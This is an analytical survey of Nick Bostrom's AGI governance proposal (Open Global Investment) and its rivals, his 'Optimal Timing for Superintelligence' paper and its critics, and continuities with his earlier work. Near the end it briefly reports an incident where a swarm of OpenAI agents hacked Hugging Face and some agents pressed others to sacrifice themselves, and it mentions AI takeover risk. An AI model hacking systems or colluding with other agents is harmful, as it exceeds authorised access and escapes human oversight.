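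Some of what the comparison leaves out favours Bostrom's argument. Governments in many countries would tax AGI Corp's profits and dividends, and spend some of the money on people who own no shares. Competition in OGI-N would leave more of the benefits with customers. He is also generous to nationalization in assuming that all Americans would have equal influence. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was so secret that Harry Truman, then vice president, learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died.

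His figures are therefore better evidence that OGI would let people in more countries take part than that it would make individuals more equal. OGI would let some people outside the United States invest, mainly those who already had money, while a nationalized American project would formally exclude them all.

### The Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat as models

Bostrom compares OGI with three other proposals. A Manhattan Project for AGI would be a secret programme of the American government. Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former Institute intern who worked on growth and risk, as an example of a writer who favours an American-led effort of this kind. A CERN for AGI would be an international laboratory, like the European one that built the Large Hadron Collider. An Intelsat for AGI would be modelled on the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network,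 in which members' votes depended on how much they invested in the system and used it.

| | OGI | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Anyone able to buy shares | One government | Member governments | Member governments, by investment |
| Public money | Little or none | Very large | Very large | Large |
| Appeal to existing AI companies | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
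| Legal basis | Company and property law | National programme | New international body | Treaty |
| Stops other projects by itself | No | No | No | No |

Bostrom thinks OGI would give both the company and the government a veto, while a national project would need only the government's approval. OGI would also keep AGI within civilian society, where courts and journalists can see more than they could inside a secret security programme. His main worry about an AGI project modelled on CERN is espionage. Physicists can share their discoveries freely, but an AGI laboratory with staff from all over the world would struggle to keep a dangerous model secret until it was safe.

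Bostrom concedes that both international models have some advantages. A CERN for AGI might be fairer than a Manhattan Project for AGI and more acceptable to the great powers. An Intelsat for AGI could seem more legitimate than an American corporation. Other countries would also avoid a tax problem with AGI Corp, since the United States would tax the company's profits and could keep most of the revenue.

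The history of Intelsat supports both sides. Governments ran a profitable technical project together, under rules that gradually reduced American dominance. But Intelsat didn't keep a monopoly, because the Soviet Union and its allies set up a rival called Intersputnik. Intelsat eventually became a private company.

Bostrom insists on comparing OGI with alternatives that have a realistic chance of being adopted, but he doesn't apply that test as strictly to OGI itself. OGI is easy to implement where it matches the present arrangement, but most of its international benefits come from additions such as large Chinese shareholdings and foreign power to switch off American data centres. An American government that refused a joint laboratory with China would probably refuse those too. Bostrom notes that the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States can block even significant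 minority stakes.

In *Open Global Investment*, an explainer from aisafety.info, Algon (2025) estimates that OGI would take months to set up and the other models years. Months is plausible for a stock market listing, but not for the treaties and foreign kill switches. Algon also rates OGI-1 as concentrating power less than the status quo, which is hard to accept because in OGI-1 one company absorbs its competitors.

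### Forethought's version of Intelsat

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) develops the Intelsat idea in enough detail for a closer comparison. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper, which its author presents as unfinished.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others have important roles in making chips. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project. They would hire one or more existing companies to do the technical work.

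The United States would get 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages, including to companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model or choosing its goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. All the founding governments would have access to kill switches, and each would hold an encrypted part of the model, so that the United States couldn't simply take it.

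Unlike OGI, this plan ends competition among its members by law, which could give researchers more time for safety work, and gives poor countries equity without making them buy it. Countries would split half of the 10 percent equally and the other half by population. If 200 countries qualified, a country with 1 percent of their combined population would own about 0.075 percent of the project, worth $750 million a year if the project earned and paid out $1 trillion annually.

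The drawback is a treaty that gives nine countries control of the most powerful technology in the world. The author tentatively prefers an international project but fears that it could be bureaucratic and concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore narrower than it looks. It is mostly about whether a race between companies is more dangerous than a monopoly, and whether the United States would accept limits on its power while it is ahead.

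### Profit and the risk of extinction

Critics of OGI doubt that shareholders should make decisions that could end humanity. Suppose AGI Corp can launch a system with a 98 percent chance of doubling the company's value and a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. An investor who thinks only about the share price would expect the launch to multiply her money by 1.96 on average. She would die too if it went wrong, but so would billions of people who had no stake in the profits. Lawsuits can't deter her, because nobody would survive to sue.

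Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than the share price, because AGI would affect their lives profoundly. The company could also become a public benefit corporation, an American legal form whose directors can pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. If the company still wanted to proceed, the government could forbid it.

The double veto would be valuable if the company and the government made independent mistakes. If each approved 30 percent of reckless launches, both would approve only 9 percent. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, because both could fear a foreign competitor or rely on the company's own safety tests. A second veto would still help, but less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

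Bostrom has conceded to readers that the paper doesn't specifically address an AI that tries to take over by itself, a danger he says is common to all the models he compares. Some readers replied that a ban on superintelligence would address it directly. According to Algon, Bostrom thinks anyone who wants to stop development needs a different proposal, since OGI is a way of governing AGI projects rather than an argument for having them.

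A related complaint is that a temporary arrangement might become permanent. Bostrom means OGI mainly for the period before full superintelligence. Once superintelligence arrives, he hopes wise AI advisers will help people reform their institutions. But by then AGI Corp might be the richest company in history, with the means to resist reform. The protections that reassure its early investors would also make the arrangement harder to change later.

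### Whether shares would slow a race

Bostrom hopes that a rival country with shares in an American company would race less hard, because it would gain something even if the Americans won. In a simple example, the winner gets a prize of 100, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If the rival races, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win. If it holds back, the Americans win safely.

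Without shares, racing is worth 45 to the rival and holding back is worth nothing. With a 20 percent stake in the American company, racing is worth 45 + 0.45 × 20 = 54 and holding back is worth 20, so the rival still races. But if a race had a 70 percent chance of ending in disaster, racing would be worth 15 + 0.15 × 20 = 18, and the rival would do better to hold back.

This matches Bostrom's own cautious claim that share ownership certainly wouldn't make America's rivals abandon their projects now, but might reduce their urgency and could be the deciding factor if everyone saw that racing was extremely dangerous. The calculation also leaves out military power. China might prefer a risky race to a safe dividend from a country that could then defeat it in a war. OGI-N also does nothing to stop companies within one country from cutting precautions to keep up with each other, the problem Bostrom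 modelled with Armstrong and Shulman in 2016.

### Whether investors could trust Washington

Foreign shareholders need to believe that the United States won't seize their shares when they become most valuable. In the appendix to the revised version, Bostrom argues that they would be better protected as owners of American property than as partners in an international agreement.

During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full atomic cooperation after it ended. But Congress cut Britain off from the technology in 1946, and the British had to develop their own bomb at great expense. A Senate-ratified treaty is somewhat firmer than such an agreement, but Congress can override it with a later law, and foreign governments then have no remedy in American courts. A foreign shareholder, however, can sue under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires due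 process and just compensation when the government takes private property.

Bostrom admits that the US government has sometimes overridden property rights, but he takes the rarity of such cases as evidence that property is fairly safe. In 1935 the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the government's cancellation of clauses that promised payment in gold. Japanese Americans lost much of their property when the government interned them in the Second World War, and survivors received $20,000 each only after a 1988 law. But these cases happened in an economic crisis and a war. The arrival of superintelligence could seem like a bigger emergency than either, so the record of ordinary years is weak evidence of how safe property would be then.

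The Fifth Amendment also lets the government take property if it pays for it. A court might award a Norwegian pension fund the market price of its AGI Corp shares, but the fund would lose its votes and any later rise in value, which are much of what foreign investors would get under the model.

Some readers objected that no foreign government could rely on a promise from the Trump administration. Bostrom replied that international investors still want American assets, and that yields on 30-year government bonds are not especially high by historical standards. He added that if people trust American property law more than other American promises, that is a reason to build on property law. This is a fair answer about relative trust, but it doesn't show that the trust is strong enough, because lending money to the United States is very different from expecting it to leave the world's most powerful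 company alone.

Another reader asked whether the model would work in China, where courts protect investors less reliably. Bostrom answered that weak protection makes a Chinese version less likely, but doesn't make it less desirable if investors could get the necessary assurances.

### People without money to invest

OGI allocates influence according to wealth, so people in poor countries would have very little. Bostrom calls this unfortunate but asks what the realistic alternative is, since people in those countries would probably have even less say over an American government project. Charities, religious organizations and national governments could buy shares on their behalf, and might let them vote on how to use those shares. But the poorest governments have the least money to spend on shares.

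Bostrom considers a more optimistic argument that the distribution of shares hardly matters. If superintelligence opened up space, one investor might own 1,000 galaxies, and a slightly generous one could give every living person about ten solar systems by donating 0.1 percent of them. But he doesn't rely on this argument, partly because we may be living in a simulation or other civilizations may have claims on those galaxies. Even if the argument is right, it might not reassure a government deciding today whether to join a race.

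In Algon's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai objects that OGI would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for increasing existential risk. Bostrom replied that these people followed the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He said society could blame them morally or raise taxes on enormous fortunes, for example by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above a trillion dollars, but that taxes close to 100 percent would amount to confiscation and be incompatible with OGI.

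His reply deals with punishment for past choices, but Dai's objection is also about incentives. If future founders expect to keep most of a vast fortune, they have more reason to start risky companies. Liability for near-disasters would reduce that incentive, and OGI allows governments to impose it.

### How close the companies had come by December 2026

When Bostrom posted the paper, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, though a few people controlled each company. OpenAI and Anthropic were private. He noted that private companies don't have to disclose secrets to competitors or explain unprofitable ethical decisions to the market, but might run short of willing private investors as their costs rose into the hundreds of billions.

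Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its costs fit Bostrom's prediction, since it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June.

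These listings let far more people invest directly in AI developers. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Anthropic reserved up to 20 percent of the offered shares for individual investors. But it offered only about 7 percent of the company, so these investors could buy at most about 1.5 percent of it in the offering. Amazon and Google each had a stake worth more than $100 billion.

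Control of Anthropic is much further from Bostrom's model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders share a single special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote either. The trust resembles the independent, public-spirited shareholders that Bostrom hoped for, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as he suggested. But a pension fund in Kenya that buys Anthropic shares gets a claim on profits and almost no say in how the company develops AI.

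OpenAI was still private in 2026 and expected to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after failing to attract enough interest in a larger round at a higher valuation. Most people could therefore invest in it only indirectly, through listed companies such as Microsoft.

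It is unclear how much of either company foreign governments own. A foreign state fund can in principle buy Anthropic's listed shares, but a large stake could attract a national security review. Five American companies and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought a further $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately alongside the offering.

It is also unclear whether the US government intends to take control of an AI company. It bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, so it is willing to own part of a strategic technology business. OGI allows for such purchases, but Bostrom says that a "golden share", which would let a government veto certain decisions, could amount to soft nationalization and fit the model less well. Only the government can promise foreign investors that it won't take over an AI company, so listing the company on a stock market can't settle the matter.

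## The dispute over the timing paper: people alive now or future generations

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will die of something, so he concludes that a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the chance of a far longer life. This surprised readers who knew him for his work on existential risk. Much of the debate since has been about whose interests he counted.

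### Two ways of counting

On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count, so human extinction is bad because of what it does to the eight billion people it kills. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. Extinction is far worse on this view because it also prevents all later generations.

Suppose that a superintelligence launched today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk. Until the launch, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year. If the launch succeeds, the survivors live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom uses figures like these in the paper's mathematical models, which calculate when a launch would be best for people alive now. Suppose also that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, has a 0.1 percent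 chance each year of ending humanity first. (That figure is invented.) A government could then compare two launch dates:

| | Launch after 9 years | Launch after 64 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI at launch | 32% | 2% |
| Average years left for people alive now | about 770 | about 310 |
| Chance that humanity survives | about 68% | about 92% |

The person-affecting view favours the early launch, because about four in five people alive today would die before the later one. The impersonal view favours waiting, because losing 55 years is trivial compared with gaining a much better chance of having a long future at all. People who disagree about which view is right could still agree about every fact in the table.

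### What Bostrom argued in 2003 and 2014

Bostrom addressed "Astronomical Waste" mainly to utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. He argued that they should care much more about safety than about how soon people settle other galaxies. In each year of delay, stars burn energy that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

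If the future could last a billion years and each year is equally valuable, 1 percent of its value is the value of 10 million years.

In the same paper, he wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, because people alive now can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. He modeled this trade-off in 2026.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had also considered, from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, whether to accelerate or slow the development of superintelligence. He thought the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built it as soon as they could do so with great care, since it could protect them from other dangerous technologies. So he had already favoured a fairly early launch, for a reason that doesn't depend on ignoring future generations.

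In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", as reducing existential risk and reaching a future that makes good use of the universe's resources. Earlier in the book, he notes that someone who cares only about existing people has more reason to rush towards dangerous technologies, because nearly all of those people will otherwise be dead within a century.

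### Where the new conclusion departs from the old one

Let p be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and k the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Let h be the yearly rate at which waiting destroys whatever you are trying to protect. Waiting a little longer improves the chance of a good launch by about kp a year, and costs about h(1 − p). The best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which gives

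p = h / (h + k).

In the example, k is 5 percent. If the goal is to protect people alive now, h is their ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about a third. If the goal is to protect humanity's future, h is the 0.1 percent chance that something else ends it, and it is best to wait until the risk is about 2 percent. Bostrom's new conclusion differs from that of "Astronomical Waste" because he now counts ordinary deaths as the main loss from waiting, whereas in 2003 the loss was a small delay to an enormous future.

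The formula also shows that waiting forever isn't best on the impersonal view. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs other existential risks against the risk from AI in this way. If those other risks were 2 percent a year instead of 0.1 percent, the impersonal answer would be close to the person-affecting one.

Bostrom retracts nothing. In a footnote he repeats the 2003 result that even very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal view, and he leaves a new impersonal analysis for future work. Introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he writes that this further work "might never get done". He adds that anyone who wants to know the best date all things considered would have to take other important factors into account. (He also leaves out the cosmic host.)

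His emphasis has changed, though. In 2003 he gave both answers in one short paper, so readers could see how much the choice of view mattered. The 2026 paper is much longer but works out only one of them. It shows in detail how the best date depends on how much less people value later years of life than earlier ones, but not how far that date can move once future generations count.

### Häggström's objections

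Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his own thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and finds it in both Bostrom's paper and a recent essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Häggström had noticed hints of it in an interview Bostrom gave in October 2025, but the paper still shocked him.

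The label is partly fair. For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That is fast compared with a global ban or a wait of several decades, but he doesn't oppose every pause.

Häggström objects most angrily to the restriction to existing people, which he calls "a kind of deniability clause". He imagines Bostrom telling critics that he only calculated what one ethical view implies. Häggström thinks this would be a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under criticism, and later returns to the bold one. He insists that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he puts off to a future that may never come.

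Häggström admits that the exchange is hypothetical, and working out what a single view implies is normal in philosophy. It becomes a trick only if the author also asserts the conclusion without the condition. Bostrom comes close to this when, before introducing the person-affecting view, he declares it "misplaced" to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, and when he repeats the surgery comparison in his abstract as a plain statement about superintelligence. The opening passage does also mention benefits to humanity's long-term survival, so he may think the surgery comparison holds on either view, but he doesn't show that it does.

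Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures wellbeing and largely ignores what people want. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would answer with an incredulous swear word rather than a figure like 1 or 95 percent. This is a guess, not a survey result, but anyone who wants to use the models to guide policy still has to explain why such a reaction shouldn't count. Häggström regards overriding it as an unattractive sort of paternalism.

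He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He writes that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he sees as a sign of a shockingly elitist mindset.

Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong. He wrote that the patient in the surgery example presumably makes the final decision, but that working out the odds beforehand can still be useful. He added that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so it makes sense to ask how various people might want to influence it.

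He is right that calculating the odds doesn't settle who should decide. But surgery is a poor comparison here, because a patient who distrusts the surgeon can refuse, while eight billion people would face this risk together, including those who had said no. Under Häggström's majority rule, a young and healthy majority could vote to wait thirty years, and a man of 80 who would have taken the gamble would die as a result. The case for asking people is strong, but no voting rule would spare everyone from a risk they had rejected.

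### Whether Bostrom hid his main assumption

On LessWrong, one persistent critic complained that Bostrom should have stated his central assumption up front, and that almost no reader would see how completely it determines the answer. Bostrom replied, "More up front than in the title?", referring to the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*.

The critic answered that considerations for existing people aren't the same as a person-affecting view, since existing people care about the future too. That is a reasonable point about the title, but Bostrom didn't hide the person-affecting stance. He names it in his abstract and explains it before he introduces any model. The critic's stronger objection is that Bostrom doesn't show how sensitive the result is to this assumption, though he does so for much less important ones.

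The same critic compared the view to that of a sociopath who will kill anyone to stay alive. The comparison is unfair, because a person-affecting view gives a stranger in Bangladesh as much weight as oneself. Another commenter pointed out that many altruists hold such views sincerely, because it isn't obvious that creating happy people is a good deed while others are suffering.

The critic also raised a historical objection. If earlier generations had reasoned like this, he wrote, they would have gambled everything on extremely slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is wrong about very slim chances. Under the simplest version of Bostrom's calculation, someone with 40 years left should refuse a gamble on 1,400 years if the chance of success is below about 3 percent. But at 5 percent the gamble gives an average of 70 years, so a medieval king using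 the calculation should have accepted on everybody's behalf. Most people now alive would think it very bad if he had, but the calculation gives their lives no weight.

Bostrom's broader reply is that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance as his final view. He thinks it may be one component of a more complicated ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament". In this method for handling moral uncertainty, each ethical theory gets imagined delegates in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the delegates bargain over what to do. He also pointed out that several of his earlier papers focus mostly on the impersonal view, and asked whether his critic would condemn those too.

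This is a good reason to write the paper, but not to set a launch date from it alone. A parliament needs to hear from its other members, and the impersonal analysis doesn't exist yet, so nobody can tell how much of the case for an early launch would remain after the bargaining.

### What people alive now want

Several commenters argued that the paper misrepresents even the people it is about. They said that ordinary people want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end, and that these wishes aren't simply for more good years of their own.

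Bostrom replied that he does discuss concern for one's children, and agreed that it favours a later launch. Concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he had "(lamely)" set aside.

That is a large concession, because a person-affecting view can include this wish without counting a single future person. Suppose someone with 40 years left to live cares about humanity's survival as much as she would care about W extra years of her own life. She must choose between launching immediately and never launching, and to keep things simple there are no other dangers to humanity. Never launching is worth 40 + W to her. Launching with a risk x of extinction is worth

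(1 − x)(1,400 + W).

At a 90 percent risk, she should refuse if W is more than about 111 years. That isn't a great sacrifice for someone who might live to 1,400, and many parents would probably make it. At a 20 percent risk, she should refuse only if W is more than 5,400 years. The commenters' objection is therefore very strong against accepting very high risks, but much weaker against accepting moderate ones.

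The commenters disagreed about how strongly people care about humanity's future, which is an empirical question. One mentioned falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But more participants did when the question drew their attention to the long-term consequences, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either side.

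### The 97 percent figure

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. People have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched and doesn't kill them, so at a 97 percent risk the average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years.

A commenter used one of Bostrom's footnotes to show how strange this is. In the footnote, Bostrom allows readers to treat the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each then scores the same as a 97 percent chance of extinction. Nearly everyone would find the deal horrifying, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble on extinction is worse, because the deal leaves survivors who can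 have children.

Bostrom answered that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy under the stated assumptions, so it would be highly misleading to say it shows a 97 percent risk to be "acceptable". His later models add other factors, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

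These replies answer the charge that Bostrom endorses the deal. They are less convincing as a complaint that he was misread, because he headed his table of such thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk". The commenter's argument also applies to the more elaborate models at lower levels of risk. In the example with two launch dates, the early launch goes ahead at a 32 percent risk, and few people would agree to kill a third of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest.

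Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper without its caveats. Bostrom said this was plausible and that he had no particular talent for staying "on message". By May 2026 the 97 percent figure had reached the Brazilian press. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) reported that building superintelligence may be rational even at a 97 percent risk of extinction, and that by the study's logic 96 disasters in 100 would still be mathematically justifiable. The article wasn't careless, since it also said that Bostrom considers only existing people and doesn't recommend an immediate launch. The table's heading made this a natural way to read him.

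### What governments count

Bostrom also defended his choice of view by arguing that voters and governments usually consider a far narrower set of interests than those of everyone alive. They care relatively little about people in other countries and not much about people who might live thousands of years from now. Governments spend much more on amenities for the present population than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors. Bostrom recalled that the Institute, and Toby Ord in particular, had tried to get British policymakers to consider future generations a little more, with very limited success.

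His critic replied that climate rules address the coming decades and nuclear waste plans cover centuries. He also suggested asking any politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He expects almost all of them would call it a catastrophe, even though it would not shorten anyone's life.

Bostrom's view is closer to how governments spend money than a view that gives every possible future person equal weight does. But giving future people little weight is very different from giving them none, especially when the danger is extinction. It's also unclear why current politics should be the standard. Bostrom thinks governments are too indifferent to foreigners, or at least he doesn't copy that indifference in his own calculations, so governments' neglect of future people isn't much of a reason to leave those people out.

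### The interviews of 2026

Bostrom repeated the argument to Steven Levy of Wired in May 2026. In the passages that Futurism quotes, he calls himself a "fretful optimist" and says he has been irked by people who argue that anyone who builds AI will kill them and their children. He says everyone is even more likely to die if nobody builds superintelligence, since humans have been dying for several hundred thousand years.

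Levy objected that in the scenario these people fear, nobody is born afterwards either. Bostrom said he had obviously been very concerned about that, but that the paper asks what would be best for people who exist now. He accepted the difference without saying how much it should matter. His slogan depends on using "everyone" to mean both the people alive at one time and humanity as a whole, which has outlived every person who was alive in 1800.

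In November 2026, Bostrom told The a16z Show that superintelligence might raise life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, and that this was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". He has no clinical evidence for such lifespans, as IBTimes UK notes in *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. The estimate comes from assuming that people of every age could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. It is a lower bound only if the launch of superintelligence goes well and the life-extending medicine works.

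Bostrom still warns about the dangers of AI. In an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, he says that alignment is far from solved and that the risk remains considerable.

He also spoke to Indian television after Amodei called for slower AI development. NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware* quotes him on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and some agents pressed others to sacrifice themselves for the group. The article credits him with saying that AI agents have become sentient, but he is quoted as saying only that some degree of consciousness in current systems is "not impossible".

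Bostrom is not known to have commented on the pauses that AI developers made in 2026. In the paper he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good, but this is a general claim, not a judgment of any company's decision.

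## How much of the Institute's work continues

Most of Bostrom's recent questions go back to work he did at the Institute, but much less remains of the organization around him. In 2016, while he ran the Institute, he was already judging the speed of AI development separately for living people and for future generations. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) nevertheless describes the timing paper as "a striking evolution" in his thinking since *Superintelligence*.

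### The two organizations

| | The Institute | The Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | AI, extinction risk, pandemics, alien life, ethics of the far future | Mostly AI, and what life would be worth after it |
| Concepts | Coined much of the field's vocabulary | Mostly reuses that vocabulary |
| People | 40 to 50 at its peak | Two publicly named |
| Training | Doctoral scholarships, two-year research posts, internships | None known |
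| Review | Journals and academic books, plus reports and drafts | Informal readers and forum comment |
| Influence | Talks to parliament, spin-off organizations, alumni in senior jobs | Press coverage and online debate |

On his homepage, Bostrom says the Institute had about fifty people at its peak, somewhat more than Sandberg's count. He still says that his research generally has the single aim of understanding our "macrostrategic situation".

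Bostrom still relies on several of the standard ideas listed on the macrostrategy topic page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. One is the technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually develop every important technological capability unless research stops. *Deep Utopia* is set in a world where they have. Another is differential progress, which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. The results of the timing models depend on how fast safety research reduces the danger from AI. But Bostrom now mostly applies such ideas, while the Institute also had people who tested them, for example by using the fossil record to estimate the natural risk of extinction.

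### From openness to share ownership

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom asked whether AI developers should publish their code and research. OpenAI had recently launched with a promise of openness, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom separated the control problem, now usually called alignment, from the political problem of getting whoever controls AI to serve the common good. He makes much the same division in his interview with Watson, where his priorities include alignment, preventing people from using AI against others, and sharing the benefits widely.

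Bostrom thought openness in AI development would probably do good in the short run by spreading useful software. His main worry was that it would bring many developers to the end of the race at nearly the same time. Suppose developers can only build a safety mechanism once the rest of the AI works, and need six months to do it. A team with a year's lead could pause to build it, but a team with a month's lead would be overtaken by a less careful rival. A mechanism that made the AI run a hundred times slower would create the same problem.

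Bostrom uses similar reasoning in all three of his recent papers on AI. This reasoning also shows why the timing paper's advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause is hard to follow, since a developer can pause without falling behind only if it is well ahead or its rivals stop too.

Bostrom also considered who would win such a race. If each researcher hits on any given key idea at a rate of r a year, then n researchers who work together for y years find all k ideas needed for advanced AI with probability

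(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

Suppose a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each idea in the time available. A team of ten then has a 65 percent chance. If everyone works in secret and must find three ideas, the team has about a 28 percent chance of finishing and the lone researcher has one chance in a thousand. If everyone publishes and only one idea is still missing, the team's relative advantage shrinks to 65 percent against 10. Secrecy therefore gives large organizations a greater advantage over what Bostrom calls a "guy in a garage".

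The answer changes if computing power is the bottleneck, because once the ideas are public, whoever can buy the most computers has the advantage. Influence over AI then follows existing wealth and power more closely. Bostrom observed that some people might prefer this to control by whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough. OGI deliberately uses shares to tie influence to existing wealth.

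The closest link between the two papers is Bostrom's suggestion, near the end of the 2016 paper, that rival developers should gain from each other's success, for example through "cross-holdings of stock". In the 2025 OGI paper, he extends this idea from rival companies to rival countries and the general public. He also argues against nationalization, which in 2016 he had treated as a possible outcome, asking only which kinds of openness would make it more likely.

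The 2016 paper also contains the reasoning behind the timing paper. Bostrom wrote that almost 1 percent of the population dies each year, so developing superintelligence sooner could matter a lot on a person-affecting view but not clearly on an impersonal one. He didn't think this mattered much for decisions about openness, because publishing more code would change superintelligence's arrival date only slightly.

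The simplest timing models assume that people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which follows from an average of 40 years left to live. That rate is right as an average over the lives of people now alive but too high for the next few years. In an earlier paper, Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.8 percent of humanity a year. If safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about one in three with a 2.5 percent death rate, or about one in six with a 1 percent rate. The best answer probably lies between the two, because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the correction still favours waiting longer.

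### The policy paper of 2018

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to describe good AI policy without choosing an ethical theory or a political side. They let X be the weight someone gives to a goal today, such as economic equality, and Y the unusual circumstances that superintelligence would bring. They then looked for a fairly simple rule, f_Y(X), for the weight that person should give the goal in those circumstances. A socialist and a libertarian start with different values of X, but both may have reason to adjust them in the same direction.

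Guaranteed income is an example. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. A libertarian who opposes such payments today because of their cost would then have a much weaker objection. She could still object to taxation in principle, so the method only reduces the disagreement.

The three authors arrived at twelve criteria and left concrete proposals to later research. OGI is one such proposal. Bostrom doesn't cite the 2018 paper in the main text of the OGI paper, but the 2018 criteria are a useful test of how well OGI serves his earlier goals.

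OGI does best on continuity, which means avoiding needless chaos and keeping wealth and power from becoming much more concentrated or passing suddenly to different people. Under OGI, existing property rights survive, and wealthy people can buy a large part of what comes next. The model also allows quick decisions, another criterion, if officials work closely with the company.

OGI does much worse on universal benefit. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the risk from superintelligence without having agreed to it, fairness requires giving her a share of the gains. Under OGI she gets one only if a government, charity or generous shareholder provides it. Bostrom defends OGI on the grounds that the realistic alternatives are worse for poor countries, but it could be better than those and still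 treat her unfairly.

The OGI paper is similarly weak on epsilon-magnanimity, the principle that any widely acceptable goal should get at least a tiny part of a vast fortune. If a state is so rich that 0.1 percent of its income could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1 percent matters far more than raising it from 0.1 to 10 percent. The principle was meant to guarantee a minimum. In the OGI paper, Bostrom says the big investors in AI plausibly include at least one slightly generous person, which is a reasonable guess but doesn't guarantee that minimum.

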